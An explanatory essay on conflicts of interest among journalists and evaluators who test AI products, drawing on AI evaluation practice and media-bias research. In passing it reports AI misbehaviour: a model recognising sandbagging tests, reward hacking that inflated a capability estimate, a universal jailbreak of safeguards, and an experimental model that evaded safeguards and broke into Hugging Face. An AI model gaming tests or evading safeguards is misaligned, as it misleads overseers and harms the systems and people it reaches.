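# Ownership conflicts and the independence of journalists and evaluators who test AI products

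## What it means for a tester to be independent

Developers, the companies that build and sell AI models or products, test their own work before release. They publish some of the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and known risks. Outside testers then check the product again. An outside tester is anyone who tests a product and reports the result without working for its developer. The usual argument for outside testing is that a developer loses money when its own tests go badly. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a workshop write-up, quotes Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence on the standard practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

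Outside testers can also have a financial interest in the result. A newspaper's owner may hold shares in the developer. An evaluation company may depend on the developer's fees, and a university laboratory may rely on its free computing credits. How much readers should trust such testers depends on what independence consists of and how much less credible a finding is when the tester is only partly independent.

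### Who tests, and who uses the results

Journalists mostly test products as the public gets them. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours talking to the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine and published the transcript, including the chatbot's declarations of love. University researchers more often build tests that others can repeat. A team from the universities of the Witwatersrand and Johannesburg in South Africa tested how well language models recognise sentiment in African languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had no outside funding and relied on university computers, rented cloud capacity and volunteers who labelled the text.

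Evaluation organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, are non-profits or companies whose main work is measuring AI systems. Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when the test suggested that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising a test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Government institutes do similar work with public money. The UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a "universal jailbreak", a single attack pattern that defeats them across many different requests.

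A hospital choosing a model for its staff cannot run tests like these itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that shared outside assessments would spare buyers from each doing their own, and would give insurers the risk data they need to write cover. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), points out that regulators and consumers use results to compare systems and decide what to allow or adopt. Developers use the findings too. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), lists confirming safety claims and supplementing the companies' own expertise among the purposes of outside assessment. There is some evidence that this works. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release.

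### Conflict of interest, bias and error

A tester has a conflict of interest when it, or whoever controls it, stands to gain or lose from the test's result. The term describes incentives, so a tester can have a conflict and still report honestly. An ownership conflict arises when the tester's owner also holds a stake in the tested company, its rival or its partner. For example, a newspaper has an ownership conflict if it reviews a chatbot while its owner holds shares in the chatbot's maker. Shares in a competing maker would also create a conflict, but the incentive would favour a bad review.

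A tester is independent in fact if outside interests don't affect the findings, and independent in appearance if a reader has good reason to believe they don't. Only independence in appearance can be inspected, which is why financial auditing has rules about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the American rule, under which an audit firm must set out in writing, before taking on a client and every year afterwards, all relationships that "may reasonably be thought to bear on" its independence. The rule depends on what a sensible outsider might think, so a firm has to declare a relationship even when it feels sure that the relationship changes nothing.

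Bias is a lean in the findings toward someone's interest, whether or not anyone intends it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points to forensic science, which had to build safeguards because even honest experts let their expectations shape what they noticed and which evidence they pursued. An error is a mistake that doesn't lean toward anyone's interest, and incompetence is a lack of skill that makes errors frequent.

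METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shows how large an error a tester can make without any motive to mislead. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a set success rate. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring to get credit without doing the work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

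Error and bias can be hard to tell apart in a single report because testing involves so many defensible choices. When the UK institute raised the token limit in one of its cyberattack tests from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the fragments of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A tester who wanted a model to look harmless could stop at the lower limit and claim to be saving money. Bias shows up, if at all, over many tests whose mistakes keep favouring the same party.

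### Five ways to depend on a developer

Ownership is the most direct form of dependence, since an owner can replace a tester's managers or cut its budget. An investor who owns both a news outlet and part of a developer has the same power over the outlet as a developer that owned it directly, and a similar reason to use it.

Income can influence a tester less visibly than ownership does. In developer-pays testing, the tested company chooses and pays its tester, and a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften the report. A publisher can also earn money by licensing its journalism to an AI company, and an evaluation organisation can take money to build a test, as Epoch AI did from OpenAI for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

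Access dependence means relying on the developer for models, data or documents that it can refuse or withdraw. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluations mostly happen because a developer opts in or commissions them, and the developer controls the terms either way. They also relay reports that developers restricted what testers could learn about a model and gave them very little time. Testers may worry that publishing something unwelcome will lose them the next invitation, and this worry can affect what they publish even if the developer never threatens them.

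Testers can also have personal stakes, such as shares in a developer, past work for it, hopes of a job there or friends on its staff. Few people can test advanced AI, and Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found evaluators and developers' staff had close social ties and similar ideas about which risks matter. A shared outlook can narrow a test even when no money is involved. Some stakes do not favour developers. Evaluation organisations gain when governments require evaluation, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' case for more auditing. Their arguments may still be sound, but readers are entitled to know about this interest.

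Finally, testers depend on legal permission. A tester who probes a product for flaws may break its terms of use, and the developer can respond by closing the tester's account or suing. Speakers at the Stanford HAI workshop called for a "safe harbour", a commitment that protects good-faith testers from such reprisals. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said there that legal protection for security research needed to extend to tests for bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs. Without that protection, testers have a reason to avoid the tests that a developer might resent most.

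These forms of dependence often occur together. An African research community designed Uhura, a test of scientific question answering and truthfulness in African languages. The team ran OpenAI's models on free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors had ties to a model provider. The project therefore combined dependence for access, a form of income and personal stakes, though none of this shows that any score was wrong.

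### The AEF-1 standard, and who controls a test

The closest thing the field has to an agreed floor is AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It dates from December 2025 and comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to its launch, presents as a network of independent evaluation organisations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the standard asks for:

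- technical access, which means at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally a view of its internal workings;
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results;
- openness about the methods.

A tester needs access, computing power and time to find a fault, and autonomy to make it public. In 2026 the Forum endorsed further conditions for embedded assessments, in which testers get much the same access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee would. Charnock and colleagues draw on these conditions when they ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

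Adan and colleagues think a standard of this kind starts too late. It assumes the tester already has enough access to grade, and organisations that own the necessary equipment drafted most of it. Their own framework starts with who controls the test, and it separates two kinds of authority, either of which a tester can hold without the other. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers, which tasks it uses, how to score them and who writes up the findings. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test runs on.

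Kenya's AI Safety Institute is their leading case. In a joint exercise by government institutes in July 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. But according to the published reports, the institutes in charge ran those tasks. They also set the scoring rules. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice its errors had little control over it. Poverty does not fully explain this pattern, because there is no record of Canada running models in any of the three joint exercises either. Canada may simply have agreed to that division of labour.

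The study also graded twelve African evaluation projects. Those whose teams designed the test but relied on someone else's infrastructure were rated "partial" at best for independence. Only two teams were rated "high", and each had both kinds of authority. They were the South African university team and Sunbird AI in Uganda, which paid for its computing from a foundation grant. This evidence is thin because the sample is small and the definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat a test. The authors acknowledge that this makes part of the link true by definition. The grading also treats a grant as the tester's own resource while it lasts, and doesn't address how wanting a second grant might affect the tester's independence.

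Still, the distinction is useful outside joint exercises too. In the UK institute's jailbreak test, the institute devised the attack and OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. Readers of any report can ask who designed the test and who owned the machinery, and the answers often differ.

### What a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage each kind of interference does. Suppose that half of all products are sound and half are faulty, and that an honest test passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 sound and 100 faulty products, 90 sound ones and 20 faulty ones pass. A reader who learns that a product passed should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is sound from 50% to 90 out of 110, or about 82%.

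If the tester changes half of all failures to passes, five of the ten sound products that failed now pass, and so do 40 of the 80 faulty ones. Of the 155 products that pass, 95 are then sound, or about 61%.

In the third arrangement, the developer hires five honest testers and, without falsifying anything, shows the public only the best result. A faulty product fails all five tests with probability 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so about 67 of every 100 faulty products can show at least one pass, as can nearly every sound product. A pass now raises the reader's confidence that the product is sound to only about 60%.

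| Arrangement | Sound products that show a pass | Faulty products that show a pass | Belief in soundness after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest test | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Half of failures softened into passes | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Best of five honest tests | over 99.9% | 67% | 60% |

So choosing among testers and withholding the other results can do as much harm as falsifying half the failures. Even with fewer than five testers, the published pass is weaker evidence. A reader who knows about the arrangement would put the chance that the product is sound at 73% with two testers and 67% with three. A reader who thinks the published pass was the only test would still put it at 82%. In the worst case, where one tester passed the product and four failed it, the chance given the full record would be about 0.1%.

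The calculation assumes that failing results are softened at the same rate for sound and faulty products. It also assumes that the five tests are independent, meaning that once the product's true condition is known, one tester's result gives no information about another's. If all five testers used the same questions and made the same mistakes, their tests would be no more informative than one, and the figure would return to 82%. Real testers share some methods, so the true loss is probably between the losses in these two cases.

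A developer with a single tester can mislead readers just by withholding a failed result. An honestly reported failure should lower a reader's confidence in the product from 50% to about 11%, but a reader who never learns of the test stays at 50%.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers do any of this. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding, and they want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers might invite one-off reviews when they expect good news. The safety frameworks they quote allow this, because Anthropic promises outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

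### When the conflict and the evidence point different ways

A finding can be correct even when the tester has a conflict of interest. OpenAI has tested GPT-5.5 on its own simulated hacking exercises and reports that the model does better when the surrounding software condenses earlier steps and keeps them available. It advises outside testers to use similarly strong set-ups, and asks those measuring its models' capabilities to include a run through Codex, its own coding product. OpenAI has a clear conflict, because it sells both the model and Codex, and higher scores help to sell them. Its advice still seems right. The UK institute, which has no model to sell, found that scores depend heavily on the resources a tester allows, and a weak set-up would hide the danger in a test for dangerous abilities. When a tester has a conflict like OpenAI's, it makes sense to look for confirmation from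 someone who does not share it, and the UK institute's finding provides some here.

A tester with no financial conflicts can still fail for lack of evidence. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's state auditor asked for data on an automated system at the state's unemployment agency. The agency, which relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests, did not produce credible, complete and timely records, and this delayed the audits that followed. METR describes a similar limit in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it declines to call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit, partly because it lacked the necessary access. In terms of the worked example, a tester with too little evidence passes sound and faulty products at the same rate, so a 50% belief that a product is sound stays at 50% after it passes. Kalkar and colleagues want testers to report "insufficient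 evidence" as a valid result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding records.

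## What studies find about owners, advertisers and news coverage

Most of the statistical evidence on whether a conflict of interest changes what an outlet publishes comes from ordinary news coverage. Many newspapers write about the same companies, but only some have an owner or advertiser with money at stake, so researchers can compare those papers with the rest. Researchers can make fewer such comparisons in AI testing, because there are fewer testers and they often use different tests on different versions of a model.

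A difference in coverage between outlets with a conflict and outlets without one doesn't prove bias. A newspaper may write warmly about a local car maker because many of its readers work there, and a company that advertises heavily may also make better products. Every study therefore has to estimate what an outlet without the conflict would have published, and the result can depend on how good that estimate is.

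### A softer tone for owners, a harsher one for rivals

On 18 May 2010 Fiat announced that its monthly sales had fallen by 26.6%. La Repubblica put the fall in its headline. La Stampa, which Fiat owned, led with a surge in Fiat's British and Spanish sales, and its subheading said that a slowing car market was dragging the company along with it. Both accounts could be accurate, but hurried readers of the two papers would have come away with opposite impressions.

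Bajo, Bigelli and Raimondo (2020), in *Ownership Ties, Conflict of Interest, and the Tone of News*, tested whether this happens regularly. They collected about 123,000 articles on listed companies from five large Italian dailies between 2007 and 2011. About 13% of the articles were about companies with an ownership tie to the paper, of which there were 37. For each article, they calculated the share of words that appeared on standard lists of negative, positive, legal and other terms. They then used a statistical model to compare a company's coverage in a paper it was tied to with its coverage elsewhere, adjusting for each company's usual coverage, each paper's usual style and the year.

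The share of negative words was 0.28 percentage points lower in articles about linked companies, a reduction of about 12% from the average of 2.24%. Legal terms such as "convicted" fell by about 3%, and positive words did not change significantly. The linked papers seem to have left out negative words without adding praise.

The effect grew with the stake. Companies that controlled the paper got about 0.42 points fewer negative words, and other linked companies about 0.16 points fewer. Companies tied to at least one of the five papers also got roughly twice as many articles in the linked paper as in the others.

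Bajo and colleagues also conclude that reputable papers slant less, but the evidence for this is weaker, and five papers are too few to settle the question. Il Giornale, which they rank low for reputation, used 0.74 points fewer negative words about linked companies, compared with 0.18 to 0.26 points fewer at the three most prestigious papers. But Il Resto del Carlino, which also ranks low, showed no significant difference. This part of the analysis also doesn't adjust for each paper's usual style, so ownership may not explain all of Il Giornale's gap.

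The main result has weaknesses too. Ownership hardly changed during the five years, so the study mostly compares papers with one another and can't show how a paper's coverage changed after a sale. It also doesn't adjust for how much each company advertised in each paper. La Stampa is based in Turin, Fiat's home city, where readers might want more news of Fiat whoever owned the paper.

Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in 2007. Kedia and Kim (2024), in *Impact of Media Ownership on News Coverage*, compared the Journal's coverage with that of The New York Times. If only the Journal turned against a company, the new owner was a more likely cause than the company's own conduct. They found that the Journal's tone towards News Corp's competitors became significantly more negative after the purchase, relative to the Times. The Journal's reporting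 also influenced share prices, so the change could have cost those competitors money.

This evidence comes from one sale and one comparison paper, the Times, which competes with the Journal for readers. The Journal was also changing in other ways. Pew Research Center (2011) found that business fell from 30% of the Journal's front-page news space in 2007 to 20% in early 2011. A paper that prints fewer business stories on its front page may keep the dramatic ones, which are often bad news, and that alone could make its tone towards many companies more negative.

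News coverage may also benefit shareholders in an outlet's owner. Activist hedge funds buy shares in a company and push its managers for changes, and bad press about the company helps them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Media in Hedge Fund Activism*, found that negative coverage before such a campaign was more severe when the fund held more shares in News Corp, which owns Dow Jones. It was less severe when the targeted company spent more on advertising in Dow Jones outlets. So a company's advertising may partly offset the influence of a shareholder who gains from bad news about it.

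The sale also damaged the appearance of independence, apparently without changing the news. In *Political Affiliation and Media Distrust*, Luo, Manconi and Massa (2026) found no evidence that Dow Jones Newswires, a news service that investors use, changed its tone, coverage or language about companies aligned with either American party. Yet share prices began to respond less to its good news about Republican-aligned companies and to its bad news about Democrat-aligned ones. Investors discounted reports that fitted the new owner's supposed sympathies, so even accurate ones became less useful to them.

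### Ratings and recommendations

Film reviews are more like product tests than company news is, because a critic examines a product and scores it. News Corp owned the film studio 20th Century Fox as well as newspapers, and Time Warner owned both Warner Bros. and Time magazine. DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, found that News Corp's outlets gave higher ratings to Fox films than to films by other studios. But News Corp's critics might have liked the kind of film that Fox made.

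DellaVigna and Hermle separated taste from bias by using individual ratings from online film platforms to match the affiliated studios' films with comparable films from other studios. After matching, they found no evidence of bias at either company, and they could rule out a bias as small as one extra star, on a four-star scale, in every thirteen films. They also found no evidence that critics skipped an affiliated studio's weaker films, that individual journalists favoured the studio or that editors interfered.

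An earlier version of the research, a 2007 draft by DellaVigna and Alec Kennedy, reached the opposite conclusion. According to the politics site Good Authority, it concluded that reviewers were "mildly biased" towards films from their own parent company's studio. The change is a reason to be cautious about any study with a rougher comparison group, including those that found bias.

Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006) report in *Do Ads Influence Editors?* that advertisers influenced recommendations in personal finance magazines. They studied mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it, and the companies that run families of these funds. In 1996, editors at several magazines, including the three in the study, had said publicly that advertisers had no influence on what they published.

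Money magazine published an annual list of 100 recommended funds. In an average year, 83.8% of the fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in Money had at least one fund on the list, compared with 7.2% of those that hadn't advertised there. Much of this gap arises because big advertisers run more funds. A single fund had a 3.0% chance of being listed if it came from a heavy advertiser and a 1.3% chance if it came from a non-advertiser.

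Reuter and Zitzewitz then adjusted for what an honest editor might consider, including past returns, fees, size and ratings by the research firm Morningstar. They also adjusted for each fund company's total advertising, since good companies might advertise more. A further $1 million of advertising in Money was still associated with a rise of 0.2 percentage points in each fund's chance of a positive mention, from a base of about 0.5%. The same pattern appeared in Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney, but not in The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal.

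The newspapers had less reason to please fund companies, which supplied 1.1% of the Times's advertising revenue and 3.8% of the Journal's, compared with 15% to 28% at the three magazines. The Journal also had fewer chances to please them, because the column that Reuter and Zitzewitz tracked there mostly reported news about funds or quoted their managers, and rarely made recommendations.

A positive mention brought a fund new money worth 7% to 15% of its assets over the following year. Readers lost little, because the funds the magazines would probably have chosen without the bias performed about as well. With so many similar funds available, an editor could favour an advertiser without recommending a bad product, so the bias mainly hurt companies that didn't advertise.

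An earlier study by Reuter, which the same paper describes, shows how favouritism can affect even a blind test. Wine Spectator accepts advertising and says it tastes wines blind. Its advertisers' wines scored slightly higher than other wines, after adjusting for scores in Wine Advocate, a magazine that takes no advertising. About half of the difference came from selective retasting, which benefited advertisers' wines. The rest may reflect honest differences in taste.

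Retesting a product after a failure lowers the value of a pass, even when every tasting is honest. It has the same effect as publishing the better of two results, which lowered that value from 82% to 73% in the previous section's worked example.

### Stories that never appear

A newspaper can also help an advertiser by not running a story. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2017) examines how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Recalls help with the comparison problem because car makers want less coverage of them and readers want more, so a newspaper that prints little about an advertiser's recall is unlikely to be serving its readers.

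Beattie and colleagues studied car recalls from 2000 to 2014 and found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The gap was larger for more severe recalls. Newspapers that competed with other newspapers for readers showed less bias. Competition from online platforms for advertising made the bias worse, presumably because the remaining advertisers became harder to replace. The researchers also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that lower coverage increased road deaths. *A Friendly Turn*, a study of advertising bias, cites research from 1986 which found that magazines with tobacco advertisers reported less on smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

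Owners of television stations had an unusually large reason to shape the news in 1996. That February, the US Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which let television broadcasters use additional airwaves for free. The federal regulator valued those airwaves at $11 billion to $70 billion. *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?* (Snider and Page, 2003; first presented in 1997) compared newspapers whose parent companies earned a lot from television with newspapers whose parent companies did not.

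Snider and Page found 18 newspapers that took a side in editorials. All 15 with little television revenue opposed the free airwaves, and all three with a lot of it were in favour. If the three favourable editorials had been distributed among the papers at random, the chance of such a perfect split would be 1 in 816. However, they set the line between "little" and "a lot" at 20% of revenue, and they acknowledge that this divided the editorials neatly while a 10% line gave a weaker result. The most prestigious papers in the sample were also mostly in the low-television group, and their editors may have had more freedom for other reasons. Columns by outside contributors leaned the same way as the editorials, but the result was not statistically significant.

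A count of editorials leaves out newspapers that published none. The Washington Post, whose parent earned 18% of its revenue from television stations, ran no editorial on the subject in the first four months of 1996. The New York Times ran two in that period and The Wall Street Journal three, all opposed. The Post may have had other reasons for its silence, and one newspaper's example isn't enough to determine which reason was decisive.

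Television covered the dispute even less. As far as Snider and Page could tell, no national network reported on it between mid-1994 and the day the Act passed. The networks replied that the subject was too complicated and dull for viewers. Yet the same three networks had mentioned high-definition television, the technology the airwaves were for, in 37 stories between about 1990 and mid-1994, when the main angle was competition with Japan. Broadcasters also ran thousands of short advertisements on their own channels opposing any charge for the airwaves. The evidence that the networks deliberately stayed silent is fairly strong, but it lacks a clean comparison group because all the big networks stood to gain.

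Gilens and Hertzman (2000), in *Corporate ownership and news bias*, studied coverage of another part of the same Act, which loosened the limits on how many television stations a company could own. They found substantial differences in how newspapers reported the change, depending on whether their owners stood to gain from it. This adds to the evidence from editorials by covering news reporting, which readers expect to be neutral. Both studies still depend on one law and one group of owners.

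Owners can also put pressure on politicians without broadcasting anything, and a count of articles would miss this influence. In January 1996 Nick Evans, a broadcaster on the board of the industry's lobby group, wrote to Senator Bob Dole, who was running for president and was the leading opponent of the free airwaves. Evans asked Dole to reconsider and reminded him of the reach of Evans's ten television stations in five states. The letter arrived shortly before the Iowa caucuses, an early and important vote.

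Snider calls the wider difficulty "the paradox of news bias" in a paper he and Page published alongside their joint work. Owners gain most from bias that nobody can detect, so researchers will tend to catch only the clumsy cases. He wants regulators to act on the appearance of a conflict without waiting for proof, as ethics rules for legislators do. This is a good argument for disclosure rules, which do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but it gives little reason to believe that a particular outlet is biased, since it applies equally to outlets that aren't. The film study shows that a careful search can also find no bias.

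### Whether the audience keeps owners honest

The risk of losing its audience might restrain an owner from slanting an outlet's coverage, but recent work on American local television suggests that this restraint can be weak. The three largest groups, Nexstar, Sinclair and Gray, now control 40% of the stations that produce news. Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026), in *Media Consolidation*, compared stations before and after one of these groups bought them, using other stations in the same market to account for local events.

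After Sinclair bought a station, mentions of local places fell by about 10%, and coverage of local politicians also fell. Nexstar's purchases had opposite effects of similar size, and Gray's had no significant effect on content. Sinclair increased advertising during local news by 6.3%, and Nexstar increased it by 3.9%. Martin and colleagues found no fall in Sinclair's news audience and could rule out a loss of more than about 3%.

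The study measures how local the news was, so it can't show whether stations favoured their owners' other businesses. It does show that coverage depends on who owns the outlet, and that belonging to a large group is a poor guide to which way an outlet's coverage will shift. It also shows that an owner can change coverage a lot without losing many viewers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro report more reassuring findings about American daily newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?*. They measured how closely each newspaper's language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Readers' preferences explained about 20% of the variation between newspapers, and the owner's identity explained far less. These results are compatible with the evidence on conflicts of interest, because an owner who wants to sell newspapers will mostly print the politics that readers like but may still intervene on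 the few stories that affect the rest of the business.

### Why the results differ

The amount at stake explains part of the pattern. Italian papers were softest on the companies that controlled them, and bias towards fund advertisers appeared at magazines that relied on those advertisers for much of their income. The free airwaves were worth billions of dollars to the television industry. One generous film review is worth much less. DellaVigna and Hermle found no bias in film reviews and give three possible explanations: the low returns to bias, the value of a reputation for honesty, and the way media groups organise their divisions.

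It also matters how easily readers can notice the slant. They can compare a critic's star rating with a dozen others from the same week, but few count negative words and hardly any notice that a recall story is missing. The 1996 editorials are an exception, because the owners' interests showed in them even though their stance was public. But readers expect editorials to take sides, so an owner may lose little by using them to promote those interests.

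Bajo and colleagues say that they can't tell whether owners ask for favourable treatment or journalists offer it, out of fear or in hope of promotion. Reuter and Zitzewitz leave open whether the magazines favoured advertisers consciously. Whether favouritism is requested or volunteered affects which remedies could work. An editorial firewall, a promise that owners and business staff will not influence coverage, may stop an owner from asking for favourable coverage, but it does much less to stop a reporter from dropping a story after guessing what the owner would like.

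These explanations were all offered after the results were known. The film study differs from the Italian one in country, medium, stakes and method, and no study has changed one of these while holding the others fixed. Some of the disagreement may also come from the quality of the comparisons, since the gap for Fox films disappeared when a better comparison was used.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI tests

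Some news outlets that cover AI have conflicts similar to those in this research. OpenAI has bought the technology talk show TBPN, which gives the show much the same conflict as La Stampa had with Fiat. A publisher that licenses its journalism to an AI company receives income from that company, as a magazine does from an advertiser. This comparison is looser, because a publisher with a contract that runs for several years may have less to fear from a single bad review.

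The next condition is that the owner can influence a verdict on a product. The film study suggests that owners often don't, but some have. In 2013, CBS stopped its technology site CNET from giving an award to a television recorder whose maker CBS was suing. The AI test must also be one that can be slanted. A columnist's account of two hours with a chatbot can be slanted as easily as any news story. A fixed set of questions with a published answer key is harder to slant, but the tester still chooses the questions, the settings and whether to repeat a poor run, and the wine retastings are a reason to be wary of repeats.

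AI tests differ most in what restrains bias. Once a chatbot is on sale, many people can review it, so an inflated score will stand out, as it would for a film. Before release, a developer may invite only one or two testers and show them material that nobody else can see, which leaves readers with nothing to compare the result with. The reassuring evidence on films is therefore least relevant to pre-release tests for dangerous abilities, where an undetected mistake could do the most harm.

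With those limits in mind, the studies suggest different things to look for:

| Study | What it would predict for AI coverage | Main difference from the original setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bajo and colleagues | An outlet that a developer controls writes more about it, with fewer negative words | The articles reported company news, and few were product tests |
| Kedia and Kim | The outlet becomes harsher towards rival developers | The evidence comes from one sale |
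| DellaVigna and Hermle | Scores stay honest where many critics review the same product | Film critics see the whole product, while AI testers may not |
| Reuter and Zitzewitz | Among similar models, the advertiser's appears more often on lists of recommendations | Funds have public records of returns and fees, so quality is easier to check |
| Beattie and colleagues | Advertisers' safety failures get less coverage, above all the serious ones | Car recalls are public, while some AI failures never become known |
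| Snider and Page; Gilens and Hertzman | Coverage of AI laws follows the owner's interests | A single law was worth billions to the owners |

Checking only an outlet's reviews of its owner's products would miss most of these effects. It is also worth reading the outlet's coverage of competitors, given Kedia and Kim's result, and checking which stories it left out, given the research on recalls and airwaves.

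These studies all concern news organisations. University laboratories, evaluation organisations and government institutes don't sell advertising, and their readers are often specialists who might notice a strange result. These evaluators also face pressures that newspapers mostly don't, such as needing a developer's permission to run a test. Research on company-sponsored drug trials is a closer comparison for them, because the sponsor pays for the test itself.

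The size of the effects doesn't carry over either, since a 12% drop in negative words is no guide to how many points a conflicted tester would add to a benchmark score. It does give an idea of how hard such a bias would be to detect. The share of negative words in the Italian articles had a standard deviation of 1.54 percentage points, while the effect was 0.28 points. Even if linked and unlinked articles were alike in every other way, a researcher would need about 485 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. An outlet that published 20 articles a year about its owner's AI models would take 24 years to produce that many.

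## News outlets with AI companies as owners, customers or court opponents

Many news organisations that test chatbots also do business with the companies that make them, or are fighting those companies in court. OpenAI owns a talk show. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns The Washington Post, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Several dozen publishers license their journalism to AI companies, and others have sued for copyright infringement. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and signed a licensing deal with Amazon in 2025.

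Most of these ties are too new to study the way researchers measured favouritism at Italian newspapers, using years of articles. The evidence comes mainly from single cases. In the clearest one, in 2013, CBS forced its own reviewers to withdraw a product award.

### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a live show about technology and business that runs for three hours every weekday. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) relays a figure in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. The show's hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, come from start-ups, not journalism. The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley's favourite tech talk show* (2026) puts its audience at about 70,000 per episode, which is small, but many of those viewers are founders, investors and executives.

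OpenAI's *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (2026) reproduces a message to staff from Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business. She promised that TBPN would keep running its own programming, choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. She also put the show under Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and said she wanted to use the team's talent for communications and marketing "outside of the show". The people who decide what TBPN tells viewers about OpenAI would therefore also help OpenAI present itself to the public.

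TBPN will stop selling advertising. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports expected advertising revenue of $5 million for 2025 and a target of $15 million for 2026, while The Next Web cites the same newspaper for a forecast of more than $30 million. The show's sponsors had included Google's Gemini division, so the change removes one conflict of interest. But it also makes the show dependent on OpenAI's money and less constrained by the risk of losing viewers, because OpenAI can keep paying for it however many people watch.

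The hosts had personal ties to OpenAI before the sale. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement maker Soylent, and had known Coogan for about 13 years. After the sale, Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to "go any easier on us". Coogan told viewers that the hosts of a live show didn't need to run anything past anyone. An owner can't easily approve live remarks in advance, but can still complain afterwards or replace the hosts.

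In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Politicians from both American parties called for investigations or legal action. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* reports that Hays said on TBPN that fear creates an opportunity to sell solutions. It also argues that the hosts' analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, which it finds unsurprising given who owns the show.

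That may be right, but according to the same article, Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast OpenAI doesn't own, was also more interested in the technical details of the break-in than in the legal questions. TBPN was also cheerful about technology before the sale. The media strategist Elizabeth Spiers told NPR's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) that its hosts generally think most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society. To separate the owner's influence from the hosts' own outlook, a researcher would have to compare how the hosts treated OpenAI and its rivals before and after April 2026.

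A count of the show's guests would also be useful. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft appeared before the sale, and Axios doubted whether competitors would keep giving interviews to a show that OpenAI owns. If they stay away, viewers will hear more from OpenAI and its partners, even if nobody at OpenAI gives the hosts orders.

### The Washington Post and Amazon

Bezos bought The Washington Post in 2013 for $250 million. Amazon has no stake in the newspaper, but much of Bezos's wealth is in Amazon shares, which gives the Post an ownership conflict whenever it tests an AI product. Amazon sells its own AI models and backs Anthropic. The Daily Beast's *Trump-Friendly Studio Abruptly Drops Movie About Tech Giant* reports that Amazon also struck major deals with OpenAI and later dropped a film portraying Altman as a schemer. This sequence doesn't prove that the deals caused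 the decision, and the example involves a film studio rather than a newsroom.

For years the evidence from inside the Post was reassuring. In 2017 the paper ran a long article suggesting that Amazon could become a dangerous monopoly. Fortune (2017) reported that Martin Baron, then the Post's editor, said he hadn't heard "one word" from Bezos about it or other critical coverage. Baron was well placed to know, since an owner's complaint would probably have reached him first. But he was also defending the paper against President Trump's accusation that it served Amazon, which gave him a reason to stress its independence.

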